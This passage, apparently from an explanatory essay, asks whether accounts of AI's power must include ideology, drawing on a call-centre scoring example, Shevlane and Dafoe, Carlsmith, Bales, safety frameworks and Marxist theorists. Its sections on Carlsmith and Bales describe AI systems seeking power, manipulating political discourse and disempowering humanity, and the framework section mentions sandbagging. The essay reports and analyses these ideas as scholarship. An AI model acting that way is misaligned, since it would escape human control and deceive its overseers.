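# Whether accounts of AI and power must include ideology and systems of thought

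## What the dispute is about

Employers, governments and technology companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to influence and control what people do, and researchers disagree about what a good account of that power must include. Some ask which tasks a power-holder must carry out, such as watching people or judging their conduct, and which of those tasks AI can take over. Critical social theorists, who study domination to help people escape it, argue that power also works through ideology and systems of thought, which shape what people want, believe and take for granted. If they are right, an accurate list of tasks could still leave out much of how AI gives some people power over others.

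A call centre might use AI software to score its workers. The software records and transcribes every call, then checks whether the worker followed the employer's rules by greeting the customer, checking their identity, staying polite and offering the upgrade. It scores each call out of 100. Workers with a high monthly average earn a bonus, and those with a low one get a warning. This account describes the whole scheme as a set of tasks (record, score, pay or warn). It also shows what AI has changed, since supervisors had time to listen to only a sample of calls and the software checks them all.

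A year later, workers at the same call centre look up their scores before they do anything else in the morning. They call themselves "an 84" or "a 70", and they think the scoring is fair. A worker whose average drops feels that she has let herself down and corrects her phone manner before any manager notices. The employer sends very few warnings because few are needed. This description is compatible with the list of tasks. The dispute is over whether an account of AI's power must include what the later description adds.

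The example is invented, but its tasks are easy to find in real workplaces. In an unpublished paper, *The Machinery of Power*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2021) give an example of a judgement that AI can now make and older software could not: whether an employee is polite to clients. Cracked Labs' *Data at Work* (2023), a case study focused on Europe, covers software that employers use to monitor and control almost every aspect of call-centre work. Social Europe's *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* presents a November 2025 survey of more than 700 British call-centre workers. It found that 81.3 per cent of agents in telecoms and finance work under constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis (software that estimates the mood of a conversation). Union representatives told the researchers that the resulting scores can affect up to 40 per cent of a worker's variable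 pay.

Contented workers are harder to find. In *Working under intensive surveillance*, Sewell, Barker and Nyberg (2012) found that call-centre employees sometimes saw performance measurement as an impartial tool that served everyone, for instance by exposing free-riders, and at other times as oppressive, imposed by managers to serve a narrow set of interests. More recent reports mostly describe distrust. Researchers writing for Social Europe heard of unexplained drops in scores and of criteria that nobody would show to the workers, though workers felt less negative where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. Much of this evidence came from union representatives, who probably hear more complaints than praise.

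A case from October 2026 also suggests that nobody should assume workers come to accept AI scoring. According to *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), a news item that relays Guardian reporting, a British legal firm uses AI to check over 50 aspects of each call, many of them with recently bereaved clients, and to send managers a pass or fail. Workers called the system "oppressive and dystopian". The company replied that it did not recognise the criticism and that the tool only supports staff and makes no decisions. The example stipulates that workers do accept the scoring, to show what an account of power would then have to include.

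### Power, and who has it

Lazar (2024) observes in *Automatic Authorities* that most scholars who write about AI and power mean "power over". The usual definition comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. By this definition, an employer has power over a worker who reads out the upgrade offer on every call but would skip it if the calls were not monitored.

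"Power to" is an actor's ability to bring about results, whether or not the actor controls anyone. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) studied a financial services company that introduced an AI tool to give feedback on its call-centre agents and guide their training. The company introduced the tool in stages, which let the researchers estimate that the training cut call handling time by 10 per cent. The effect was larger for newer workers, who put clients on hold less. This is a gain in "power to" because the company and its agents can get more done in an hour. The 10 per cent figure does not show whether the company also tightened its control of the agents.

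In both cases the power belongs to an agent, in the philosophical sense of a person or organisation that can act. Structural power, by contrast, is the advantage or constraint that comes from a person's position in society rather than from any one actor's deeds. For example, a worker with rent due in a town with one large employer cannot easily walk out over a scoring rule, even though no manager put the worker in that position.

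Shevlane and Dafoe exclude structural power by definition. Lazar also reserves the word "power" for agents, arguing that other concepts can describe what structures do to people's prospects, but no other concept describes one agent's power over another. He adds that a theory of agents' power still needs a theory of structures, because structures often determine who has power over whom. His definition of a social structure includes widely shared beliefs and desires, which makes the call centre hard to classify. The workers' belief in the scoring looks like part of the structure if it is just widely shared, but like the result of an exercise of power if management set out to produce it, since Lazar counts influencing people's beliefs and desires as one way to exercise power over them.

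### Ideology, discourse and system of thought

"Ideology" has two senses, and switching between them causes much confusion. In the critical sense, ideology is the beliefs, meanings and habits that help keep an unjust order going, often by making it seem natural or fair. Suppose that the call centre pays badly and drives its staff too hard. The workers' belief that a low scorer deserves low pay is then ideology in the critical sense, because it helps a bad arrangement last. Someone who thinks the pay and pace are decent would consider the same belief reasonable. So anyone who uses the word critically must show that the order is unjust, and reporting what the workers believe is not enough to show this.

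In the descriptive sense, an ideology is any organised political outlook, whether or not it is false or harmful. The manager's free-market liberalism is one and the union representative's socialism is another. Something can be ideological in one sense and not at all in the other. For example, a scoring program might show no political leaning on any questionnaire and still reinforce the belief that low scorers deserve what they get.

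Discourse means the settled ways of speaking about a subject that determine what can be said, by whom and with what authority. In the call centre, people talk of "quality", "coaching" and "areas for development". These words make it easy for a worker to ask how to raise her score, but hard to ask whether anyone should score a conversation with a widow about her husband's will. Colleagues treat a quality manager's remark on the worker's tone as an assessment, but they would treat her remark on the manager's tone as a complaint. One workplace can hold several discourses. In the study by Sewell and colleagues, employees drew on two opposed ones to make sense of the same measurements.

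A system of thought consists of the categories and standards of truth through which a society knows people and things, and which its members rarely notice. A call-centre worker who argues that her score of 62 should have been 75 rejects the number, but she still accepts that a number can state the quality of a conversation. She probably also accepts that a correct number would be better evidence than her own memory of the call. Winiecki and Wigman (2007) report something similar from an ethnographic study in *Making and Maintaining the Subject in Call Centre Work*. The organisation's technology, architecture and management together produced "truth" claims about the workers, who guided themselves by those claims, and so strengthened them, even while resisting. The study predates today's AI, but a score that software attaches to every call is much the same kind of claim.

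### Three readings of "must include"

The claim that an account of AI's power must include ideology can mean at least three things, and people often treat an argument for one as support for the others.

The claim that accounts of AI and power must include ideology can be about definition, meaning that ideology is part of what power is. On this reading, an employer that gets its workers to see the scoring as fair exercises power over them, just as it does by offering a bonus. Anyone who counts only the recording, judging and paying mistakes part of power for the whole.

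The claim that accounts of AI and power must include ideology can also mean that nobody can explain or predict AI's effects without it. Suppose two call centres have the same software, rules and bonus. In one, workers think the scoring is fair and managers issue five warnings a month. In the other, workers think it is a swindle and managers issue fifty. An observer who knew only the tasks would have predicted the same number of warnings for both. Some older evidence suggests that attitudes matter even under heavy monitoring. In *(Not)hanging on the telephone*, Fernie and Metcalf (1998) compared call centres to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one unseen watcher could observe every inmate. Yet they noted that disaffected agents still found ways to avoid work, such as taking a call and saying nothing until the caller hung up. Software that scores every call would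 probably catch that trick, so this is only weak evidence about AI.

The remaining reading is that policy will miss harms in practice if it ignores ideology. A labour inspector who counts complaints, pay cuts and dismissals will find little wrong in the contented call centre. If the workers are content because a year of scoring has taught them to expect nothing better, they have been harmed in a way that the inspector's counts do not measure.

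A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. For example, someone might hold that shaping people's beliefs is by definition a form of power, but find that the workers at the call centre obey for the bonus and would obey just as well if they despised the scoring. Her definition of power then includes ideology, but ideology does not explain why these workers obey. She may also think that limits on recording and a right of appeal would deal with every harm she can find, in which case policy can ignore ideology too.

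A second person keeps strictly to Dahl's definition. For him, power is getting people to act, and the workers' belief in the scoring is a condition that makes power easy to exercise. A dry summer helps to explain a forest fire, but dryness isn't part of the definition of a match. He accepts the claim about explanation, because he needs to know what the workers believe to predict the number of warnings, but he rejects the claim about definition. He can also reject the claim about practice. The researchers who wrote for Social Europe want British law to require human oversight of AI scoring, and they want workplace committees to monitor how employers use it. A legislator could vote for both without holding any view about ideology.

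The claim about practice is the hardest to hold alone, but it is possible. Suppose the bonus would have kept the workers compliant even without their faith in the scoring. Then the bonus is enough to predict what they do, and someone who defines power as control of behaviour has no reason to change the definition. It may still be bad for a woman to judge her own worth by a score out of 100, and a law that deals only with pay and dismissal will not address that. Her view of herself is also an effect of AI and so needs explaining, but a year of daily scores may be enough to explain it. Ideology would then be a product of the tasks, and the inspector would have to look for it as a harm without needing it to explain anything else.

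The readings also require different kinds of support. No survey of call centres could show what the word "power" ought to cover, but comparing two workplaces with the same software could give strong evidence for or against the claim about explanation. The claim about practice requires both facts about what policy has missed and a judgement that what it missed was a harm.

### Who holds which view

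Shevlane and Dafoe hold that actors exercise power over others by performing certain tasks, some of which machines can take over. They acknowledge that this account leaves out ideology. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) also starts from tasks, defining advanced AI partly by its skill at those that bring significant power in today's world.

The case for including ideology and systems of thought draws on Karl Marx, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, Michel Foucault and the political theorist Steven Lukes. Foucault studied how systems of thought form the people whom others govern, and Lukes counts the shaping of perceptions and desires as a third dimension of power. These thinkers do not share a single view of power. In a 2025 preface to his book *Power: A Radical View*, published by Circus Bazaar, Lukes attributes power only to agents, not to impersonal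 structures or forces of the sort he finds in Foucault, and he mostly declines to comment on AI. Lazar takes a middle position. He considers only the power of agents, but he includes people's beliefs and desires among the things AI helps those agents shape.

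## Accounts of AI's power that start from tasks and capabilities

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether AI is especially well suited to helping some people exercise power over others, and which of its capabilities matter most for this. They need a theory of power that has a place for machines, and they begin with Dahl's definition. Dahl pointed out that saying A has power over B does not explain where the power comes from or how A uses it. Shevlane and Dafoe concentrate on how A uses it.

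They observe that in many cases A has to do some work, such as writing a message that will persuade B, watching B for signs of disobedience, or physically blocking B's way. They generalise this into the task-based view of power, and in their abstract they put it strongly, writing that power "can only be exercised through the performance of certain tasks". They move from "many cases" to "only" because, they argue, A needs some means of having a deliberate effect on B's behaviour. So the argument covers power that somebody sets out to use, though Dahl's definition, as they quote it, doesn't contain the word "deliberate".

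Performing the tasks is necessary on this view, but a power-holder also needs what Shevlane and Dafoe call background power resources, such as money, a reputation or the legal authority to punish. Software in a call centre can score every conversation, but the scores would have little effect on the workers if the employer couldn't pay bonuses or fire anyone. Dahl made a similar distinction between the passive "bases" of power and the means of exploiting them. Shevlane and Dafoe don't claim that their view is especially new, but describing power in terms of tasks is useful to them because machines perform tasks.

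Some of those machines are as simple as a speed bump, which makes drivers slow down without a police officer. In the spring of 1942, a physicist at Cornell wrote "SECRET" by hand on every page of a long report on nuclear research, and at the end he pleaded for a stamp to do it with. Automation increases A's power when it makes a task cheaper, faster, more accurate or better fitted to the situation, which is roughly like hiring more people or more skilful ones. A can then control more people, succeed more often, or control more of what each person does.

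### The punched-card census

Shevlane and Dafoe's main historical case is the punched-card machine, for which they draw on the historian Jon Agar. Clerks punched answers into cards as patterns of holes, and a machine sorted the cards. The US government took seven years to produce the tables from its 1880 census, so officials had the full results for only about three years before the next count began. With the machines, it produced the tables from the more complicated 1890 census in two years.

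The machines mainly sped up the processing of answers, since people still had to ask the questions and punch the cards. But faster processing also changed which questions were worth asking. In 1911 the British state could for the first time ask how many children each household had and compare the answers with the father's occupation. Officials meant the results to inform eugenic policies, at a time when people worried that the working classes were growing too fast relative to the classes above them. The state later used the machines for welfare accounts, soldiers' pensions, records of disease in the army and information about local crime.

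The census case shows a state becoming much better at one part of control. Census tables don't make anyone do anything by themselves, so the state gains power in Dahl's sense only when it acts on them. The case does support Shevlane and Dafoe's claim that a single improvement in handling information can spread across many activities of government. They call a technology with this kind of reach a general-purpose power technology, because it changes how actors exercise power across many areas of life. Their other examples include writing, cameras, computers, walls, doors and locks.

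### Four ways to change what someone does

To find out which tasks matter across many areas, Shevlane and Dafoe look at four ways A can intervene in B's behaviour: restrictions, incentives, instructions and persuasion. Each requires A to collect data about B's situation, process it to decide what to do, and carry out the decision.

A restriction makes an action impossible or very difficult. The walls of medieval European cities forced travellers to come to the gates, where gatekeepers asked them a standard list of questions and checked the answers against rules about who could enter. Today a vehicle can restrict its own driver. When a terrorist drove a hijacked truck into a Berlin Christmas market in 2016, the truck's automatic braking system detected the collisions and stopped it early.

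An incentive makes an action more or less attractive by attaching a reward or penalty to it. Speed cameras, for example, already automate much of the work of penalising speeding. The camera measures a car's speed with radio waves and photographs the car if it is over the limit. Software then reads the number plate, a server looks up the driver, and a fine goes out in the post. The local authority still needs the legal power to issue the fine.

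A speed camera applies a simple rule that fines any driver above a set speed. It is much harder for a court to decide whether somebody took "reasonable care", or for an employer to decide whose politeness to reward. Ordinary software could do little with such concepts, so people had to make the judgements.

A instructs B by telling B what to do as events unfold. Shevlane and Dafoe assume here that B will comply. They treat the reasons for compliance separately, mentioning that it might come from incentives or from the cultural, bureaucratic or personal authority of whoever gives the orders. A's power can grow without B becoming more obedient. Before the telegraph, governments had to let diplomats abroad negotiate largely on their own judgement. Once telegraph lines reached the diplomats, ministers at home could direct the details. One US admiral complained that the cable had turned an officer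 who "really was somebody out there" into an errand boy. The diplomats and officers already accepted their governments' authority, but the telegraph let the governments use it more fully.

Belief and desire enter the account through persuasion. Shevlane and Dafoe say that people have long seen the ability to shape what others know and think as a form of power, and they quote Lukes's remark that A can exercise power over B by "influencing, shaping or determining his very wants". They define persuasion more narrowly than Lukes's remark suggests. For them, A persuades B by writing and delivering a message that wins B over, and B then acts voluntarily.

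The examples that follow are all messages, including those carried on horseback for medieval kings, targeted advertisements, emails that remind people to pay their taxes, and propaganda spread by social media bots. In March 2020 England's National Health Service was texting more than a million people every day to say that they were especially vulnerable to COVID-19 and should isolate themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI to help write such messages, choose who should receive them and work out which version will persuade each recipient.

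They don't regard the four interventions as a complete list and briefly add three more. Recommender systems select which articles, posts or answers a user sees, so they can persuade with material that somebody else produced. Nudges make a choice slightly easier or harder. Selective disclosure means revealing or withholding information because of how the other person will react, as when a drug trial doesn't tell patients whether they received the placebo. They say that all of these need the same steps of collecting data, processing it and intervening.

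### What AI contributes

On this account, AI's special contribution is to the processing. Shevlane and Dafoe describe four capabilities that help with several kinds of intervention. AI can work with more varied data, including speech, images and free text, and convert one type into another. It can identify individuals by face, voice, writing style or walk. It can evaluate behaviour against a much wider range of concepts than older software could. It can predict how people will respond to different versions of an intervention.

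The call-centre software from the earlier example already uses some of these. A more advanced version might predict which kind of feedback would raise a particular worker's score, and then give that feedback.

Shevlane and Dafoe think that identification gets too much attention relative to the other three, partly because it has less room to improve. They consider evaluation more important because it means control no longer has to depend on things that are easy to count. An employer no longer has to rely on hours worked or customer ratings, and the system need not give anyone a numerical score. They also argue that people associate prediction too closely with online advertising. A speed camera enforces a fixed limit, and the local government has to work out whether enforcing it reduces accidents. A future system might be given the goal of reducing accidents and choose when and how to intervene,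 much as a chess program looks ahead before choosing a move.

The paper leaves the generation of text and images off its list, which is meant to include only the capabilities with the most general application. This choice was easier to defend in September 2021 than it is now, when many people know AI mainly as software that writes. The omission doesn't damage the theory, since producing a message already counts as a task in persuasion, but the paper contains relatively little about the kind of AI that now talks with people at length.

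Shevlane and Dafoe also do not expect AI to spread power evenly as more people gain access to it. States and large firms are best placed to collect data on individuals and own most of the background resources, so in many areas, Shevlane and Dafoe write, AI will act as "a force multiplier for existing forms of authority".

### What Shevlane and Dafoe leave out

In their conclusion, they imagine a critic who complains that they have distorted how power works to make room for AI. They concede that the kind of power they emphasise is "relational, intentional, and grounded in micro-level activity", meaning that it holds between particular actors, somebody means to use it, and it consists of small, specific acts. They acknowledge that this neglects the role of ideologies or "systems of thought", which they associate with Marx, Bourdieu and Foucault's earlier works, and that some readers may think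 the account loses too much by excluding structural power.

They briefly defend their view of power by saying that, even if it is not fully comprehensive, it still represents "a very widespread and important social phenomenon". In doing so, they neither deny that ideology is power nor claim that it can be reduced to tasks, and they leave others to argue whether it can. It is unclear which claim about ideology they mean to concede, since they might accept that power includes more than their definition covers and still think that the tasks explain most of what AI changes.

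The paper does not discuss discourse. It cites Foucault, whom many readers would associate with the subject, but only as a historian of the records that officials kept during outbreaks of plague in seventeenth-century France, and as a source for the idea that software makes employees more "legible" to a manager.

Shevlane and Dafoe also decline to say whether the changes they describe would be good or bad, and they say they only begin to address who would gain the most power. Their paper is about the means of control, and it only partly explains why one group rather than another comes to hold those means.

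### Power as something an AI system might seek

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* also starts from tasks. Shevlane and Dafoe mostly have in mind governments and companies that use AI on people, while Carlsmith asks whether AI systems themselves might gain so much power that humanity permanently loses its own.

He says a system has "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, grant significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, business, military and political strategy, and persuading or manipulating people. To pose the danger he describes, the system must also make and carry out plans, and understand well enough what gaining or keeping power would allow it to do. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about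 5 per cent, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10 per cent.

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. Money and computing capacity are both power in this sense. This is power to do things rather than power over others, because a system could have a great deal of it on an empty planet. The definition is important to his argument because, if power helps with almost any goal, systems with very different goals could all have a reason to seek it.

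That inference is open to question even if the definition is fine. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument needs the even stronger claim that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of disempowering everyone, which Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fail to establish. His objection concerns what AI systems would want and doesn't challenge Carlsmith's list of powerful tasks.

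Carlsmith's report treats ideology and discourse mostly as things that an AI system could use. His list of ways such a system might get people to work for it includes payment, threats and persuasion, with "moral/ideological appeal" as a form of persuasion. Under social influence, he suggests that the system might manipulate existing political and moral discourse in its favour, and compares this to Russia's intervention in the 2016 US election. In a footnote, he also counts ideologies and cultures, along with countries and corporations, among the groups that have been the most powerful "human actors". This treats an ideology as an actor itself, rather than as a message that one actor sends to another, but he doesn't develop the thought.

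Carlsmith also recognizes that no fixed list of tasks is adequate, but he decides to tolerate the imprecision. The skills that bring power can change dramatically as society and technology change. For instance, a talent for political persuasion brings more power where leaders have to win elections than where they inherit their positions.

In his opening caveats, he restricts the report to "a very specific type of worry". He says there are many other reasons to worry about AI, and he focuses on power-seeking rather than on every way AI systems might have the wrong objectives. He doesn't assume that humans should always keep power, and he mostly sets aside what humans might owe to AI systems. He doesn't list ideology or structural power as omissions in these caveats, perhaps because he needs only enough of a theory of power to judge whether AI systems could take control.

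### Three ways for humans to lose power

Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI systems acquiring a great deal of power would not by itself mean that humans lost it, because that inference confuses "power over" with "power to". If A has illegitimate power over B, then B has lost something. But a researcher who grows rich by discovering a cure for cancer gains power to do many things without taking power from anyone, and the patients gain some too. Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems gaining "power to", so further steps are needed to show that people would end up with less power.

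Bales describes three ways in which AI might disempower humans. The first, domination, occurs when AI systems have illegitimate power over humans. The power must be illegitimate because some control doesn't disempower people. In an example Bales takes from the philosopher Amy Allen, a good basketball coach controls much of what the players do, but with their consent and for their benefit. The second, incapacitation, occurs when people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, for instance because AI systems have taken the resources they need. The third, disenfranchisement, is the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Humans would be largely disenfranchised, but not incapacitated, if they lived well on Earth and controlled most of its resources while AI systems built a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy.

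How likely any of this is depends on the AI systems' goals and capabilities. A system with a modest goal has little need to control civilisation, but one that aims for as much of something as possible, everywhere and for ever, might need to. Systems would have most reason to control people if they were strong enough to do so but still weak enough to benefit from human labour or be threatened by human resistance. Even then, trade might take fewer resources than force. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require very strong assumptions about AI, for which the existing arguments are speculative.

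Bales deals with belief in footnote 21, part of his discussion of disenfranchisement. Citing Lukes, he writes that one way to exercise power is to influence people's preferences and beliefs so that they align with your interests. AI systems might therefore influence civilisation indirectly by shaping what humans want and believe. Bales says that this isn't disenfranchisement, but that it raises similar issues and that much of his discussion applies to it.

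He doesn't explain why it falls outside the definition, but presumably it does because humans would still be making the decisions. If voters kept all their present rights and sincerely used them to vote for what AI systems had led them to want, humans would have lost nothing by a measure that counts only who makes the decisions. This resembles the call centre where workers believe in their scores and managers rarely need to warn them, except that here an AI system rather than an employer benefits from what people believe.

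Bales openly sets other matters aside. He mostly doesn't ask whether each kind of disempowerment would be bad, and he doesn't examine what would happen if a group of humans used AI to seize power. He also leaves out the possibility that widespread use of AI makes the world too complex for humans to understand and shape. In that case people would lose power even though no AI system had set out to take it. This possibility is therefore closer to structural power than anything he analyses in detail.

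### Persuasion in company frameworks and the EU code

AI developers use a version of this approach in their safety frameworks, which name certain dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them, and require stronger precautions once a model may have crossed one. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on internal evaluations and expert assessments of what the model could do. Such a threshold requires a capability that someone can test, and companies have disagreed about whether to include persuasion, with some changing their own position.

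OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk in the original version of its Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It graded each risk from "low" to "critical". According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company's recent models had already risen to "medium" on persuasion when OpenAI decided to stop evaluating models specifically for that risk.

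The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, tracks three areas of capability, and persuasion is no longer one of them. Persuasion is also not on the framework's secondary list of risks that need more research, which includes long-range autonomy and "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

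OpenAI's new test for inclusion may help explain the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a danger must now be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A slow change in what many people believe could be severe and still fail the test, because it would be hard to measure and would not happen at once. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue.

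The replacement measures also work differently from a threshold. A ban on using ChatGPT for political campaigns applies however persuasive the model is, so nobody has to measure its persuasiveness. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to the removal of persuasion and noted that other laboratories' frameworks also lacked it. In September 2025, Google DeepMind, one of those laboratories, added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework.

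European regulators have kept manipulation on their list of AI risks. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) names four risks for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers who follow the code must always assess all four, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code is voluntary, and its chairs describe it, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, as one way for companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act.

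A company that follows the code has to assess manipulation even if its own framework leaves it out. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the code and with a California law (OpenAI, 2026). It said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The code's definition of harmful manipulation covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised messages that target large populations or important decision-makers. It places particular emphasis on long conversations and on influence that people cannot reasonably detect. Experiments can test for some of this, for instance by measuring whether people change their minds after talking to a chatbot.

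But "strategic" and "targeting" suggest that somebody, or perhaps the model, is trying to produce the effect. A chatbot might gradually change what millions of users take for granted even though nobody designed it to and no single conversation was misleading. That would be hard to classify as harmful manipulation. A developer might still have to consider it under the code's "risks to society as a whole", a category for which the code has no specific test.

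## Theories that treat ideology as power over belief and desire

The EU code starts with somebody who sets out to manipulate people, whereas theories of ideology start with the puzzle of why many people go along with arrangements that seem to harm them, even when nobody is trying to influence their opinions. The sociologist Charles Tilly put it this way in 1991: "Why don't they rebel continuously, or at least resist all along the way?"

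Lukes (2005), in *Power*, reproduces Tilly's list of possible explanations for apparent obedience. People may be secretly rebelling. They may get enough in return to make obedience worthwhile, or they may get drawn in while pursuing something else they value, such as esteem. They may lack the means to resist, or force and inertia may hold them in place. They may also be unaware of their true interests, because someone has misled them or they have never encountered another way to see their situation. Tilly's last explanation is "all of the above", and Lukes agrees.

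So a theory of ideology has to explain only the obedience that pay, fear and inertia don't, and give an observer a way to recognise it. In the invented call centre, workers can earn a bonus, they can receive a warning, and they believe the scoring is fair. Any of these might explain why they obey.

### Marx and Engels on ruling ideas

In *The German Ideology*, written in 1845 and 1846 but not published in full until 1932, Marx and Engels claim that "the ideas of the ruling class are in every epoch the ruling ideas". They attribute this to ownership, since the class that controls the means of material production, such as land and factories, also controls "the means of mental production". They don't list these means of mental production, but printing presses and schools are obvious examples. People who lack them have little say over which ideas circulate.

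Marx and Engels also say that some members of the ruling class make their living as thinkers and specialise in perfecting "the illusion of the class about itself". The others are too busy running things to come up with many ideas of their own. The two groups can become quite hostile to each other, but they stop quarrelling when something threatens the whole class. The ruling class mostly believes its own ideas, so none of this requires a conspiracy.

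A class that wants to rule has to present its interest as everyone's interest. Under the aristocracy, people talked of honour and loyalty, and under the bourgeoisie (the owners of capital) they talked of freedom and equality. Where king, aristocracy and bourgeoisie are still fighting for control, the separation of powers passes for an "eternal law". A rising class's claim to represent everyone can be partly true at first. When the French bourgeoisie overthrew the aristocracy, many workers could rise, but only by becoming bourgeois themselves.

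An observer should therefore compare what people profess to be with what they are, which Marx and Engels say every shopkeeper can do but historians cannot. The observer can also check whether the leading ideas change when a new class takes over. It is harder to tell whether the ruled believe those ideas. In the same chapter, Marx and Engels claim that if the workers ever had theoretical notions such as religion, circumstances dissolved them long ago. Control of the presses could explain why some ideas fill the newspapers, but not why readers accept them.

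Marx and Engels would ask who owns the call centre's software and who decided what "quality" means. They would point out that the employer presents its interest in cheap, compliant labour as a standard of good service that benefits everyone. They wouldn't expect a leaflet explaining this to change much, because they thought such ideas disappear only when people overthrow the social relations that produce them.

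### Gramsci on consent and common sense

Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist, took up the problem of belief in notebooks he wrote in a Fascist prison. Revolution had failed in Western Europe, and he wanted to know why workers consented to capitalism, especially in democracies. He used "hegemony" to mean rule that rests on consent as well as force. Althusser (1970) notes in *Ideology and Ideological State Apparatuses* that Gramsci thought the state included churches, schools and trade unions as well as the police and the courts.

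In these institutions and in daily life, people pick up what Gramsci called common sense, a jumble of assumptions they rarely examine. A worker might believe both that hard work is rewarded and that bosses favour their friends. Gramsci thought some of these assumptions were sound and that a rival movement could build on them.

Lukes sets out two incompatible interpretations of what Gramsci meant by consent. The political theorist Joseph Femia interprets consent as a state of mind. At one extreme, people feel a deep obligation to the existing order. At the other, they think it is shamefully unjust but can't imagine a workable alternative. Femia complains that Gramsci never makes clear how much of this range he means to include.

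The political scientist Adam Przeworski treats consent as a way of acting. Workers consent to capitalism when they act as if they could improve their material conditions within it, for example by bargaining for higher wages. Their consent reflects real gains and has limits, beyond which there may be a crisis. Przeworski thinks that a few people can be mistaken about their interests but that a whole population can't stay deluded. This is a historical claim and needs historical evidence.

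An observer who followed Femia's reading would talk to the call-centre workers. A worker who says "I deserved that 62" consents more deeply than one who says that every call centre does this. On Przeworski's reading, it would be better to cut the bonus and watch what the workers do. If they stopped chasing scores, they were probably consenting to a bargain. If they carried on, their beliefs might be part of the reason, though they might also be afraid of losing their jobs.

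### Althusser and the policeman's hail

Louis Althusser, a French Marxist philosopher, began with how a society maintains itself. The owner of a spinning mill has to replace his machines and raw materials, and he needs a supply of workers with the right skills. Althusser argued that the workers must also submit to the rules. Schools teach both the skills and the submission. Children learn to read and add while learning the attitude that suits the job they are likely to get, so future managers learn how to give orders.

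Althusser called the government, army, police, courts and prisons the repressive state apparatus, because they work mainly by force. He called schools, families, churches, political parties, trade unions, the media and the arts ideological state apparatuses, because they work mainly by ideology. The difference is one of degree, since armies also teach values and schools also punish. Many of the ideological apparatuses are private, but Althusser counted them as part of the state because he cared about how they function rather than who owns them.

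Althusser thought the church had been the most important ideological apparatus in the Middle Ages and that the school had replaced it. No other institution has every child as its audience for eight hours a day, five or six days a week. Pupils leave at different ages for different kinds of work, each group with an outlook suited to its work. This benefits the capitalist class by continually supplying the workforce it needs. But he rejected the old theory that a few cynical priests and despots invented ideology to fool everyone else.

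Althusser also rejected the assumption that people have ideas first and then act on them. He paraphrased the philosopher Blaise Pascal: kneel, move your lips in prayer, and you will believe. On this view, a person's beliefs exist in her actions, which institutions organise through their routines. He admitted that he had not proved this and asked his readers to be well disposed towards it.

In Althusser's best-known example, a policeman calls out "Hey, you there!" in the street, and nine times out of ten the right person turns round. By turning, he recognises that the call was meant for him, and Althusser says that this makes him a subject. Althusser calls the process interpellation, or hailing. "Subject" can mean either a free person who is responsible for her actions or someone under an authority. Althusser argues that people submit because they think of themselves as free and responsible,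 so most of them "work all by themselves" and the police deal with the rest.

The policeman is an awkward example because he belongs to the repressive apparatus, and a person might turn round simply out of fear. Althusser says that guilty feelings can't fully explain how reliably people respond, and he adds in a note that the police hail suspects in a special way. Neither remark explains how an observer could distinguish recognition from fear.

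A larger difficulty is that the street scene is only an illustration. Althusser thinks people are always already subjects, since a family has a name and a place waiting for a child before it is born. If everyone is hailed, researchers cannot compare people who have been hailed with people who have not. They can still compare two schools or workplaces to see whether different routines produce different kinds of people.

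According to Pippa, critics usually accuse Althusser of functionalism, which means explaining institutions by the part they play in keeping the system going. If everything schools do turns out to help capitalism, nothing a school did could count against the theory. Pippa disputes the charge, drawing on the manuscript from which Althusser took the essay. Althusser also partly answers it in the essay itself. In a postscript, he says that a class has to fight continually to make its ideology the ruling one, and he allows that exploited people can resist inside the institutions. He calls teachers who turn their lessons against the system "a kind of hero", but he thinks they are rare.

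Althusser would probably treat the morning score as a hail. A worker who sees the number and thinks "I'm an 84" has answered the hail, and she then corrects her own phone manner as a free and responsible person. He would be less interested in her opinion of the software than in her routine of logging in and looking at the score.

### Open conflict, the agenda and the shaping of wants

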